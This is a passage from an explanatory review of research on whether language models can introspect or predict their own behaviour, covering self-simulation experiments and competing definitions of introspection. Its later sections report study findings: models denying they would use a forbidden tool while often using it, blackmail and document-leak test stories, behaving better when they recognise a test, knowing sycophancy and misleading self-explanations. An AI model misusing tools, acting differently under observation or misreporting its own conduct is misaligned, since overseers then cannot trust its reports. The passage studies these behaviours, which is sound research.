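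The researchers scored both by their distance from the reasoned outcome, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model chooses A with probability *p* after reasoning and the forecast is *q*, the distance is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The error measure is zero when the forecast is exactly right and grows very quickly when a forecast is confident and wrong. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer than its immediate answers to the outcome it reached after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden access to how it will decide in the longer term.

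A model could get the same result just by becoming less confident when someone mentions careful reasoning. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.6 after reasoning, and its immediate answer gave A a probability of 0.95. The distance between them is 0.56. A forecast of 0.7 would reduce the distance to 0.02, but so would a forecast of 0.5, which takes no self-knowledge. A useful control would be a forecaster that gives 50% for every dilemma, much like Binder's baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

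Naphade and colleagues also found that, on average across the tasks, models predicted their own responses better than other models did (*p* = .021). But the other models hadn't been trained on the target's responses, as they had been in the 2024 study. The comparison is even harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately kept dilemmas on which models disagreed, and two of the three models used to select them were also among those tested. Another model's inclinations were bound to be a poor guide to the target's in such cases, which makes the similarity problem worse.

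The sample of 196 dilemmas is large enough to detect a substantial effect, although a single model wrote them all, so they may share patterns typical of its writing. The size of the advantage is less clear. In the paper's summary of the four tasks, self-prediction averages 64.2%, and five of the ten models listed beside it have higher averages. If those scores show how well each model predicts the whole group, as they appear to, then several models predicted the group better than the average model predicted itself.

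### Looking for the simulation inside the model

None of these scores shows how a model arrives at its forecast. To find out, researchers have to examine the network itself, which they can do with any open model. Binder and colleagues suggested doing this with Llama.

Naphade and colleagues examined attention in a different open model, Qwen3-32B, while it worked on the dilemmas. Attention is the part of each layer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. In one sample dilemma, the forecast and the immediate answer began to diverge at layer 60, where the model's attention was spread over more of the text during the forecast. Copying this wider pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the forecast and the immediate answer. The researchers call the effect attention diffusion and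 found wider attention at this layer across all the dilemmas.

Copying the pattern was an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation. But it left about three quarters of the difference unexplained, even in the example Naphade and colleagues analysed. The request for a forecast was also several sentences longer than the request for an immediate answer. A longer prompt gives a model more tokens to attend to, which could spread its attention regardless of what the extra sentences were about. To rule this out, the researchers would need a control prompt of the same length that didn't mention the model's future decision. Broader attention might also mean only that the model was using more of the details in the dilemma, as they suggest. That could improve the forecast without any simulation of the reasoning to come.

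They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its responses with particular words, and then asked it what its first word would be. It often answered correctly, although it had never trained on that question. But the response itself begins with that word, so the model could succeed by ignoring the question and answering the original prompt. To prevent this, Binder and colleagues had asked for properties such as the second character. The objection applies less to a similar test on the second word.

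Blandfort and Pawar offer a simpler account of what Binder's training does, which they present as an interpretation, not a finding. When a model responds to a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response, so finetuning might only have to connect that information to the answer. This would explain how 30,000 examples could teach the skill so quickly, and why it doesn't extend to broad tendencies, which no single forward pass has to represent. The account is close to the two-step one, but it depends less on the model "imagining" anything. A language model predicts the next token at every point in a text, including quoted text. While processing "Near the summits of Mount", it may therefore arrive at "Fuji" whether or not anyone then asks about its response.

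Other recent work examines whether models can report what is happening inside them now, whereas a self-simulator has to work out what would happen if it received another prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted patterns of activity that represent a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report low-level internal signals, and finds that components that detect inserted patterns also help to report signals that arise naturally.

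Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model simulating its own forward pass could explain Binder's results, and they argue that claims about self-monitoring need evidence from inside the network as well as from behaviour. Whether a successful simulation would count as introspection is a separate question. To test the two-step account, a researcher could ask an open model for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" and look for a representation of "Fuji" in the middle layers. She could then replace it with a representation of "Etna", without changing the question, and see whether the prediction changed from "u" to "t". If it did, the model would be taking the letter from an internal response, as Binder and colleagues proposed. If the prediction stayed "u", the model probably produced it some other way, perhaps by learning which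 letters often come second in its answers.

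## Is an accurate self-prediction self-knowledge or only consistency?

Even if replacing "Fuji" with "Etna" inside the model changed its forecast, that wouldn't show that the model had treated the question as one about itself. If someone asked for the second letter of the word that comes after "Near the summits of Mount", the model would presumably compute "Fuji" and pick out the "u" in the same way, and that wouldn't count as self-knowledge.

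Thane Ruthenis raised this objection in October 2024, in the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the LessWrong post in which Binder, Chua and colleagues summarised their paper. The researchers replied that they accepted part of it but thought their results were still interesting.

### Dropping the words "if you were asked"

One example in the discussion used the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The hypothetical question is what the third letter of the model's response would be if someone asked it for the next country. Ruthenis suggested that finetuning teaches the model to ignore the hypothetical and work out the third letter of the next country. To predict itself correctly, the model then only has to continue the list the same way twice. An outsider has to continue it as a different model would, so we'd expect the outsider to do worse.

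On this reading, untrained models do badly because they try to engage with the hypothetical and get confused, and training teaches them to stop trying. Ruthenis wasn't sure this was what happened, but thought it was the kind of shortcut that training tends to produce.

Another commenter offered an analogy from statistics. If someone randomly splits a dataset in half and fits both a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one. That resemblance comes from using the same method twice, so it isn't evidence that linear regression has insight into itself.

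The researchers first argued that if the hypothetical question were a mere rephrasing, models should have answered it well even before finetuning. But GPT-3.5 before finetuning was worse at predicting itself than Llama was at predicting GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence against Ruthenis's account, which already allows for confusion before training.

The researchers also replied that a model can't succeed by repeating itself, because it still has to pick a letter out of "Honduras", its object-level response. This extra step does make the task harder. Models did much better when asked only to reproduce their response, and GPT-3.5 could often do that but struggled to extract a property. However, the extra step is about spelling. Ruthenis compared it to asking for the name of the 42nd US president's mother, which models can answer without writing "Bill Clinton" first. Answering that question also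 takes two steps, but neither teaches the model anything about itself.

The researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, and based their argument on how the two examples differ. Any capable model that has read about Clinton can work out that his mother was Virginia Kelley, but no text implies that Llama will continue the list with Honduras. GPT-4o couldn't predict Llama's responses as well as Llama could, even after training on thousands of them, so Llama must have been using something that GPT-4o lacked.

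That seems right, but Llama may only have had its own way of continuing lists, as Ruthenis said. The other experiments don't separate the two views either. When training on Claude's responses changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its forecasts partly changed to match, as they would if it were answering the embedded question with its new habits. The match between forecasts and the real frequencies of different responses has a similar explanation. Someone can find out how often a black box produces a number ending in 7 by running it many times and looking at the last digits, without knowing how it works. The commenter who made this comparison thought it would be more impressive if a model could state the frequencies in one answer.

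The comparison with outsiders may also be flawed, because the researchers put the question to both models in the second person. GPT-4o had to answer questions about "your response" when the right answer was Llama's response. If the word "your" makes GPT-4o more likely to give its own answer, the comparison will understate how well it can predict Llama's. The researchers assumed that enough training would overcome this but hadn't tested it.

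A better test would use cases where the hypothetical question and the embedded one have different answers. For example, researchers could take a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, tell it that the capital is Canberra, and then ask for the second letter of the answer it would give if asked for the capital in a new conversation, without that correction. The correct prediction is "y", from "Sydney", but a model that ignores the hypothetical part will say "a", from "Canberra". (Current models know the capital of Australia, so researchers would have to find more obscure mistakes.) A wrong answer would be hard to interpret, since people also struggle to set aside what they have just learned. But a model that regularly got such questions right would be doing more than rephrasing them.

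### Whether dropping the words matters

People who use Gordon's ascent routine ignore the words "do I believe that" and decide whether they believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by thinking about the cities. Many philosophers regard this as an ordinary way of knowing one's own mind. So if a model predicts its response to a question by simply answering the question, that alone doesn't show that it lacks self-knowledge.

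But a person who decides that Manchester is bigger can also say that she believes it, that her brother disagrees, and that she may be wrong about the cities without being wrong about her belief. A model that has only learned to skip the words "do you believe" in a question might be unable to do any of this.

Binder's trolley example was part of his answer to Ruthenis. He argued that even a model using this minimal strategy could learn true facts about itself, given two premises:

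1. What the model says about its hypothetical behaviour tracks its actual behaviour.
2. The behaviour tells us something about this model in particular.

He accepted that consistency alone could make the first premise true. For the second, he contrasted two questions. How a model would answer when asked for the capital of France reveals nothing specific to it, because any competent model would say Paris. Whether it would recommend that a business introduce subscription fees arguably reveals something specific to it, since models may differ in how much weight they give to making money.

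The first premise holds only loosely for the models Binder tested, which were right about half the time on new kinds of prompt. Their forecasts did vary with their behaviour, so the forecasts carried some information about it. But we don't usually say someone knows a thing if her source is wrong half the time, even when it happens to be right. The newer models that Blandfort and Pawar trained come closer to meeting this standard.

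Self-simulation can't provide the information needed to support the second premise. A model that imagines the question about fees may find that it would recommend them. To learn that this is distinctive, it would have to know what other models recommend, just as the woman at the lever needs to know how many other people would pull it. A researcher with a table of other models' answers can judge this better than the model can. Distinctive behaviour can also be uninformative. Few models may finish a sentence exactly as Llama does, but the second letter of Llama's completion shows nothing about its values. Binder acknowledged the same about most of the properties his team tested.

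If both premises hold, anyone who reads the model's answer can learn something true about the model, but it's less clear that the model has learned it. When a model gives the letter "n" after working out "Honduras", it is the researcher who interprets the letter as a fact about the model. The case for self-knowledge would be stronger if the model could use its answer as information about itself. For example, a model that predicted it would recommend subscription fees might then warn a user that it tends to favour whatever raises revenue, or ask for a second opinion. A model that could do this reliably would seem to have some self-knowledge, even if it made the prediction by answering the embedded question. If it could only produce the letter, "consistency" would describe its ability better.

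Binder also argued that the more complicated the behaviour, and the more a model can reason about it, the more it could learn this way. This is plausible, but it means that most of the learning comes from the reasoning afterwards. Consistency gives the model its response, *f(s)*, and what else it learns depends on how well it can work out *g*, what the response shows.

### Four standards for introspection

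Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of self-knowledge would count as introspection. The disagreement is partly about words, but the choice of definition also affects what someone could conclude from a model's reports.

Binder and colleagues define a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the first model's training data doesn't report it when asked the same question. "I am GPT-4o" doesn't count, because the model probably saw its name in training. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might count, but not if the training included a lot of negative feedback on the model's arithmetic, since another model could draw the same conclusion from it.

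One commenter objected that nothing could satisfy this definition, because the training data determine the whole model and therefore everything it does. One reply was that a model also depends on the random numbers it started from. But someone with those numbers and enough computing power could repeat the training and get the same model. In practice, then, the standard depends on what another language model can work out from the data, which is much weaker than requiring that the fact can't be derived at all. The standard also doesn't specify how the first model gets the fact. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Binder and colleagues make the narrower aim clearer. They set aside emotional awareness and other abilities that people count as introspection, and claim only to study access to facts about oneself.

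In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard. They were replying to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had suggested that a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helps cause the description. Song and colleagues think this counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and his fever caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

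Their own example is another kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. They asked four models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge from the sentence whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after one meant to be factual, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

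On this standard, introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation seems bound to fail if the outsider can use the model, because simulating a response takes at least as much computation as producing it. The outsider can submit the prompt, read the response and pick out its second letter with about the same computation and almost no errors. Song and colleagues reject self-prompting for this reason, and they say that moving the same process inside the model wouldn't help. Yet they cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged access. Those results compare the model only with other models that couldn't query it, so whether they show privileged access depends on which outsiders the standard includes.

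This standard also gives different results for people and models. Nobody else can run the decision process of the woman in bed, so her self-simulation may well be more reliable than any prediction an outsider could make with as little effort. A model's self-simulation has this advantage only over people who can't query the model. A model could do better with long responses if it had a shortcut. For example, it might be able to name the detective in a story without generating the story, while an outsider would have to generate it. But that wouldn't be a full simulation, and Binder's models couldn't do it.

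Singh and colleagues think privileged access is necessary but not enough. They also require what they call second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of one of the model's own states. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but it represents only the review. They apply the same reasoning to Binder's results. If a model computes "Fuji" and reads off the "u", the other models' failure to match its accuracy suggests privileged access. But "Fuji" represents a mountain, and nothing in the process has to represent the fact that the model is about to say "Fuji".

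They admit that they have no direct test for such representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest some signs, such as whether the model uses the supposed self-representation to hedge its answers or control its behaviour. That is close to asking whether the model can use a self-prediction as information about itself. They also accept that there are looser notions of introspection, including settling what one believes by asking what is true, and say their criticism isn't directed at those.

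Lindsey would call a model's knowledge of how it would respond to some prompt self-modelling or self-simulation, and keep "introspection" for access to its present internal states. An introspective report has to be accurate and depend on the state it describes, without that dependence going through anything the model has already written. It must also come from an internal recognition of the state. If researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and it answers a question about its thoughts with "I am thinking about love", it may only have finished the sentence with the word it was inclined to say. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a model asked about a letter in its hypothetical answer uses a present state if it takes the letter from an internal representation of "Fuji".

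| Standard | What it requires | Whether self-simulation meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A correct report that a stronger model with the same training data can't give | Yes, when the response is specific to the model |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than any equally cheap outside method | No, if outsiders can query the model |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a representation of one's own state | Only the privileged access |
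| Lindsey | An accurate, internal report that depends on a present state and on recognising it | No, he counts it as self-modelling |

All four standards allow that self-simulation can produce true forecasts. Binder's standard may be enough for finding out how a model will behave, although running the model directly will usually be better. For finding out something that nobody can observe in the model's outputs, the other three require evidence that self-prediction doesn't supply.

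That evidence is hard to get even with experiments on present states. In Lindsey's main experiment, models sometimes noticed a concept he had inserted into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which they inserted nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models that had seemed to detect insertions often reported one here too. Even when the models could answer that the interference came through the prompt, they couldn't tell the cases apart. They may have been detecting only that something was odd, not that someone had altered their internal states.

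### Forecasting an answer and reporting a feeling

To explain introspection, Binder and colleagues describe Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. She knows what she is thinking about, and the people around her don't. The paper's experiments instead test whether a model can predict what it would say. Alice may be quite sure that if a classmate asked how she was, she would say "Fine, thanks." She would be right, but neither she nor her classmates could learn from that prediction whether she was fine.

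The same problem arises with the question "Are you suffering?" A model can use self-simulation to predict its answer. If it would answer "no" because its developers trained it to, then the accurate prediction is also "no", and this prediction is no better evidence about suffering than the answer itself. A prediction about the second letter of a response is different because it concerns the output itself, whereas an answer about suffering is only a report that may be true or false.

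One reason to distrust such reports comes from a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms*. The reader points out that the internet contains a great deal of writing by people examining their own thoughts. A model that learns to predict this writing learns what a person would say after introspecting, which the reader compares to training in acting. But the reader allows that if a model's processes were already similar enough to a person's, examining them might be the easiest way for the model to imitate that person.

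Binder's team still thought their results mattered for a model's moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake. People now assume that a model's answers to questions about this come from its training data. If models can report facts about themselves that aren't in the data, it may become worth asking them whether they are suffering or have unmet desires. The team studied behaviour because it can be checked. Researchers can't yet read a model's internal states well enough to tell whether its description of them is true, and there may be no human words for some of those states.

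In the discussion, a critic replied that predicting one's outputs isn't the same as knowing one's internal processes. Binder's team agreed that the results don't make all self-reports trustworthy. They argued that finding some special access to themselves in models should make the models' reports of sentience seem more promising, because finding none at all would have made those reports seem less likely to be informative.

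This is a fair argument, but it should raise confidence in the reports only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's reports of feelings are informative. She sees a 90% chance of finding an advantage in self-prediction if the reports are informative, and a 70% chance if they aren't, since self-simulation could produce the advantage without any access to feelings. Finding the advantage should raise her 10% to 12.5%. Failing to find it would have lowered it to about 3.6%, which means that a negative result would have been stronger evidence against the reports than the positive result is for them.

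Another commenter gave a simpler example, in which a model has a tool that lets it send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and see the response. The tool makes the self-prediction tests trivial, apart from a few errors due to randomness in the responses. But it doesn't help the model answer questions about its welfare or true preferences. If the model used the tool to ask "Are you suffering?" a thousand times, it would only learn how often it says yes.

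This objection is stronger for feelings than for preferences. If preferring one thing to another just means tending to choose it, a model that prompts itself with a thousand choices can learn a lot about what it prefers, and so can anyone else who runs the same prompts. But people who ask about a model's true preferences often want to know whether it would mind not getting its way, and they can't learn that from a list of its choices.

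## Do language models know how they would behave in situations that matter?

A model's prediction of the second letter of its response is easy to check but has little practical use. A developer is more likely to want to know whether a model would lie for a client or use a tool it has been told not to use. Running the model is the best way to find out, but this takes a lot of computation when a situation unfolds over dozens of steps, and no developer can build every situation in advance. Asking the model would take much less computation. Binder's models were no better than outsiders at predicting their own sycophancy, but that was only one kind of behaviour.

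### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of nine kinds of behaviour. Some were simple, such as how often a model answers exam questions correctly, gives up a correct answer when the user objects, or picks an answer it thinks is wrong because it earns more points. Others were treating applicants differently by race or sex, lying under pressure, and misusing tools. Two measured how often a model acting as an airline's customer service agent broke the rules for an insistent customer or passed him to a human. The last used stories in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The study has twelve entries: one for each of six smaller models, and two each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran with and without written reasoning.

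In the test of whether models give way to users, the model answers 20 questions in each exam subject, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. If a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history and 40% in chemistry, a good forecast would give chemistry the higher number. The researchers scored forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects, so a model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

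They varied how much information the model had and whom the question was about.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
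| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | +0.28 |
| The average of other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the exact items | +0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The fourth row is the most important control. A model that correctly predicts it will give in more often in chemistry may know this about itself, or it may only know that chemistry questions are hard and that AI systems tend to give in on hard questions. To distinguish these, the researchers showed it the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do. If the model knew something specific about itself, its forecasts about itself should have predicted its behaviour better than its forecasts about agents in general. They were slightly worse, and the data are consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.03.

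The +0.35 for other models' forecasts makes the models look slightly worse at knowing themselves than they are, because it comes from averaging many forecasts, which tends to cancel out individual errors. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts separately with every model's behaviour. On average, the forecasts correlated at +0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and at +0.25 with another model's, so models still had almost no advantage in predicting themselves.

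Seeing its own record didn't help a model more than it helped other models, either. When Claude Sonnet 4 saw a model's measured rates and predicted the rest, it reached +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the model itself. Claude might just be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read each other's. The models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

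### How much there was to know

If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing for a model to know specifically about itself. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and let *c* be the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach, given the noise in the measurements. The share specific to the model is then

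1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, for example, the share would be 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. The failure on exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, but on most of the other tests there was plenty for the models to know about themselves.

The airline result is weaker evidence against the models than that share suggests, because each model faced only seven test situations. The models also saw only the start of a conversation that could take many steps, so they may have failed because they couldn't predict what the customer would do.

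Forecasts made from the exact items gave a small hint of something more specific. They still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour after the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could explain, mostly on discrimination and on giving way to users. The researchers point out that this isn't necessarily self-knowledge, because any insight into the items that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect could also produce this correlation. In the development data, models had also predicted themselves noticeably better than they predicted others on exam accuracy and tool misuse, but this advantage disappeared in the final test data, where it was +0.03 for exam accuracy and −0.11 for tool misuse.

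### "I would not"

When given only a description of the tool-misuse test, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. The models whose behaviour varied enough to be scored used it about 42% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on never used it, so their predictions were true, but a reader couldn't have told them from the false ones.

A true denial of this kind doesn't raise a model's correlation score. If a model never misbehaves, its behavior doesn't differ between situations, so there are no differences to predict. The researchers had to leave out nine combinations of model and test for this reason. The main scores therefore can't show whether the best-behaved models know that they are well behaved.

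Models also expected better of themselves than of others, much as Epley and Dunning's students did. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given a description of the test forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. They also forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves than for other agents. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating on new data.

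They suggest asking about AI agents in general to avoid the flattery. This removes most of the average bias, but the individual forecasts are no more accurate. With the exact items, the typical error was 24 points for the general question and 23 for the personal one. On choosing wrong answers for points, forecasts from a description were on average 2 points too low when the question was about the model itself and 31 points too high when it was about AI agents in general.

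The two questions may also invite different kinds of answer. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of answers to "would you" questions from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the final question was changed to ask about AI agents in general. A model may say "I would not" to state a policy, without estimating anything. Moran's gambler does something similar when he resolves to stop, but his resolution can keep him from gambling, while a model's statement in one conversation usually has no effect on what it does in another.

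The denials grew stronger when the description spelled out the bad behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero once the description made clear that the test was about picking a wrong answer for points.

### Whether the models were simulating themselves

Similar answers to the general and personal questions could mean that the models used a theory of how AI systems behave, or that they used self-simulation for both. A model could answer the general question by imagining its own response and assuming that other agents would do the same.

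The researchers partly addressed this by rewriting the descriptions so that the word "you" didn't appear before the final question. Forecasts from the personal and general questions were still equally accurate, but a model could imagine its own response without seeing the word "you". The comparison of +0.27 with +0.25 is better evidence. If a model were running its own decision process, its forecasts should fit its own behaviour best, at least on tests where models differ, but they did so only slightly.

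Self-simulation could fail when a model has only a description of a situation, because the description may leave too much out. A model told only that a user objects to a correct chemistry answer has to invent the question and the objection. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by having another model write full scenarios from the descriptions, then running each tested model on them. Forecasts based on what the models actually did in these invented scenarios still reached only +0.14. The forecasts did much better on the blackmail stories, at +0.56.

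These scenarios also let us test whether the models were simulating themselves. If a model imagined a scenario and predicted its response to it, the forecast should match its behaviour in scenarios written from the same description. Forecasts about giving way to users had almost no relationship to behaviour in those scenarios. Forecasts about picking wrong answers for points matched behaviour in the real test (+0.18) better than in the invented scenarios (−0.02). Only the forecasts about discrimination showed the pattern we would expect from simulation. So the models seem to have relied mostly on general beliefs when they had only a description.

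It's less clear what the models did with the exact items they were given. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking a model to write its answer to an item first and then turn that answer into a forecast. If its forecasts became much better, this would mean models can simulate themselves but usually don't when asked for a percentage.

The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at forecasting from descriptions. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.17. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models make better use of the exact items, but it also improved their forecasts about AI agents in general. The study used only a low level of reasoning, so longer reasoning might help more.

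Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Such a model could correctly predict what it would do in ordinary use and still score badly, because it acted differently in the test.

### When training changes the behaviour it describes

A developer could give a model a record of its own behaviour and train it to predict how often it behaves in each way. But this training changes the model, so it may learn to describe behaviour it no longer has.

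Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and 151 categories of questions. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". After training, all four were much better at predicting this tendency in categories they hadn't trained on. But the tendency itself also shifted with training, by about 27 percentage points on average in Llama 3.3 70B and only 5 in Gemma 4 31B. Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts after training correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so scoring them against the old behaviour would have overestimated the model's self-knowledge.

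Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. Gemma's forecasts of its own discrimination improved by 0.41 after training. But forecasts of Gemma's discrimination based on the average behaviour of other models also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. The remaining improvement of about 0.29 may come from Gemma learning about itself, and the gain didn't carry over reliably to other tests.

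Training on single responses helped even less. When Llama forecast its behavior from descriptions, the examples that taught it to answer questions like Binder's raised its average correlation only from +0.18 to +0.19. A model can learn to predict the second character of its next response without learning to predict how often it gives in to users.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, which makes the training labels inaccurate. *Would this change your answer?* describes a way to prevent this. While training Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of changes to its prompts, the researchers penalised it for departing from the original model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. Its behaviour hardly changed, so the labels stayed accurate. Its predictions didn't improve, however, so changes in behaviour probably weren't what had limited them.

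### Asking a copy instead of imagining

Sometimes a model needs to estimate what it would have decided without a certain fact. For example, a model helping an employer might need to judge a job application as it would have without knowing the applicant's race. People find this difficult, as Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight showed, but researchers can check a model's estimate by deleting the fact and running the model again.

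Christian and Mazor (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. For each decision, they wrote a version for every combination of two genders and four races, and a blinded version that mentioned neither gender nor race.

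They measured the model's leaning towards "yes" in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". If *p* is the probability of "yes" and 1 − *p* that of "no", the leaning is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A leaning of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between the answers and the blinded ones, regardless of direction.

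| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To say what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To answer a blinded version as if it had never seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking directly for a self-prediction produced the worst results. If Qwen would have been undecided without the information, an error of 1.34 logits towards "yes" would take it from 50% to 79%, and an error of 5.46 would take it to 99.6%. A large shift doesn't always change the decision, since going from 99% to 99.99% is also a shift of 4.6 logits. But asking directly made Qwen much more likely to say "yes" overall, especially when it would have said "no" without the information.

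The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black applicants. A model can treat groups more equally and still make very different decisions from those it would have made without knowing which group each applicant belonged to. Comparing only applicants of different races could therefore make the instructions seem to work when they didn't.

The last row of the table is the most informative about self-simulation. The models had the correct blinded scenario written out, so they didn't need to imagine it, but they couldn't respond as though the original weren't also there. Some of the shift may come from the unusual instructions, because any extra text can change a model's answer.

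Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the models were asked what they would have decided, Qwen used the tool in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. When Qwen called a copy, about two thirds of its prompts still contained gendered pronouns, and the models sometimes left out the question.

To see how models would use a correctly blinded answer, the researchers wrote conversations in which the model had already made a blinded call to a copy of itself and received the copy's answer. Both models mostly followed that answer. Their own answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

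A model that actually calls a copy of itself can read how the copy responds to a prompt instead of guessing. The copy runs the ordinary decision process without the forbidden fact. The model still has to choose the right situation, and Qwen's pronouns caused trouble at that step. If the copy's answers vary, one call won't show how often it would give each. The situation must also fit in a prompt, so the model can't learn this way what it would do after working for a company for three months.

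Knowing the answer doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In another experiment, Christian and Mazor gave the models 60 disputes, such as flatmates arguing about dirty dishes, and told them which side was the user's. They then gave each model the verdict a copy of it had reached without knowing which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. It's also possible that GPT-4.1 treated the copy's verdict as one piece of evidence and weighed it against its own biased opinion.

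### Whether the findings on privileged access conflict

Models may still have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence of such knowledge in models' explanations of their decisions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases and asked each for a decision and an explanation, for example whether a patient had heart disease and why. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation.

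The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so other models' explanations provided most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

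The advantage may partly come from written reasoning that only the model could see. The Gemma 3 models didn't reason this way and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection. But the explanation could help even without introspection. A model that thinks chest pain is the most important symptom will probably mention it when explaining one diagnosis and rely on it again for the next patient. An outsider might have reached the same diagnosis because of the patient's age. Comparing the model with a near twin, as Song and colleagues did, would show how much of the advantage comes from having the same opinions.

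Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, where the average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved. Across all the datasets, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models, depending on which model wrote them.

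The counterfactual study, *Would this change your answer?*, gave outsiders a much better chance. Its questions came from real mistakes, such as Gemma misreading a programming function because two inputs were named "max" and "min". A model might have to say whether it would still make the mistake if the inputs were named "a" and "b". An outsider did just as well as the model after training on the same set of about 24,000 examples.

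According to *Would this change your answer?*, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and did find an advantage. Their questions were narrower. The researchers put a hint in the prompt and asked the model to predict whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. A typical hint in such experiments is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

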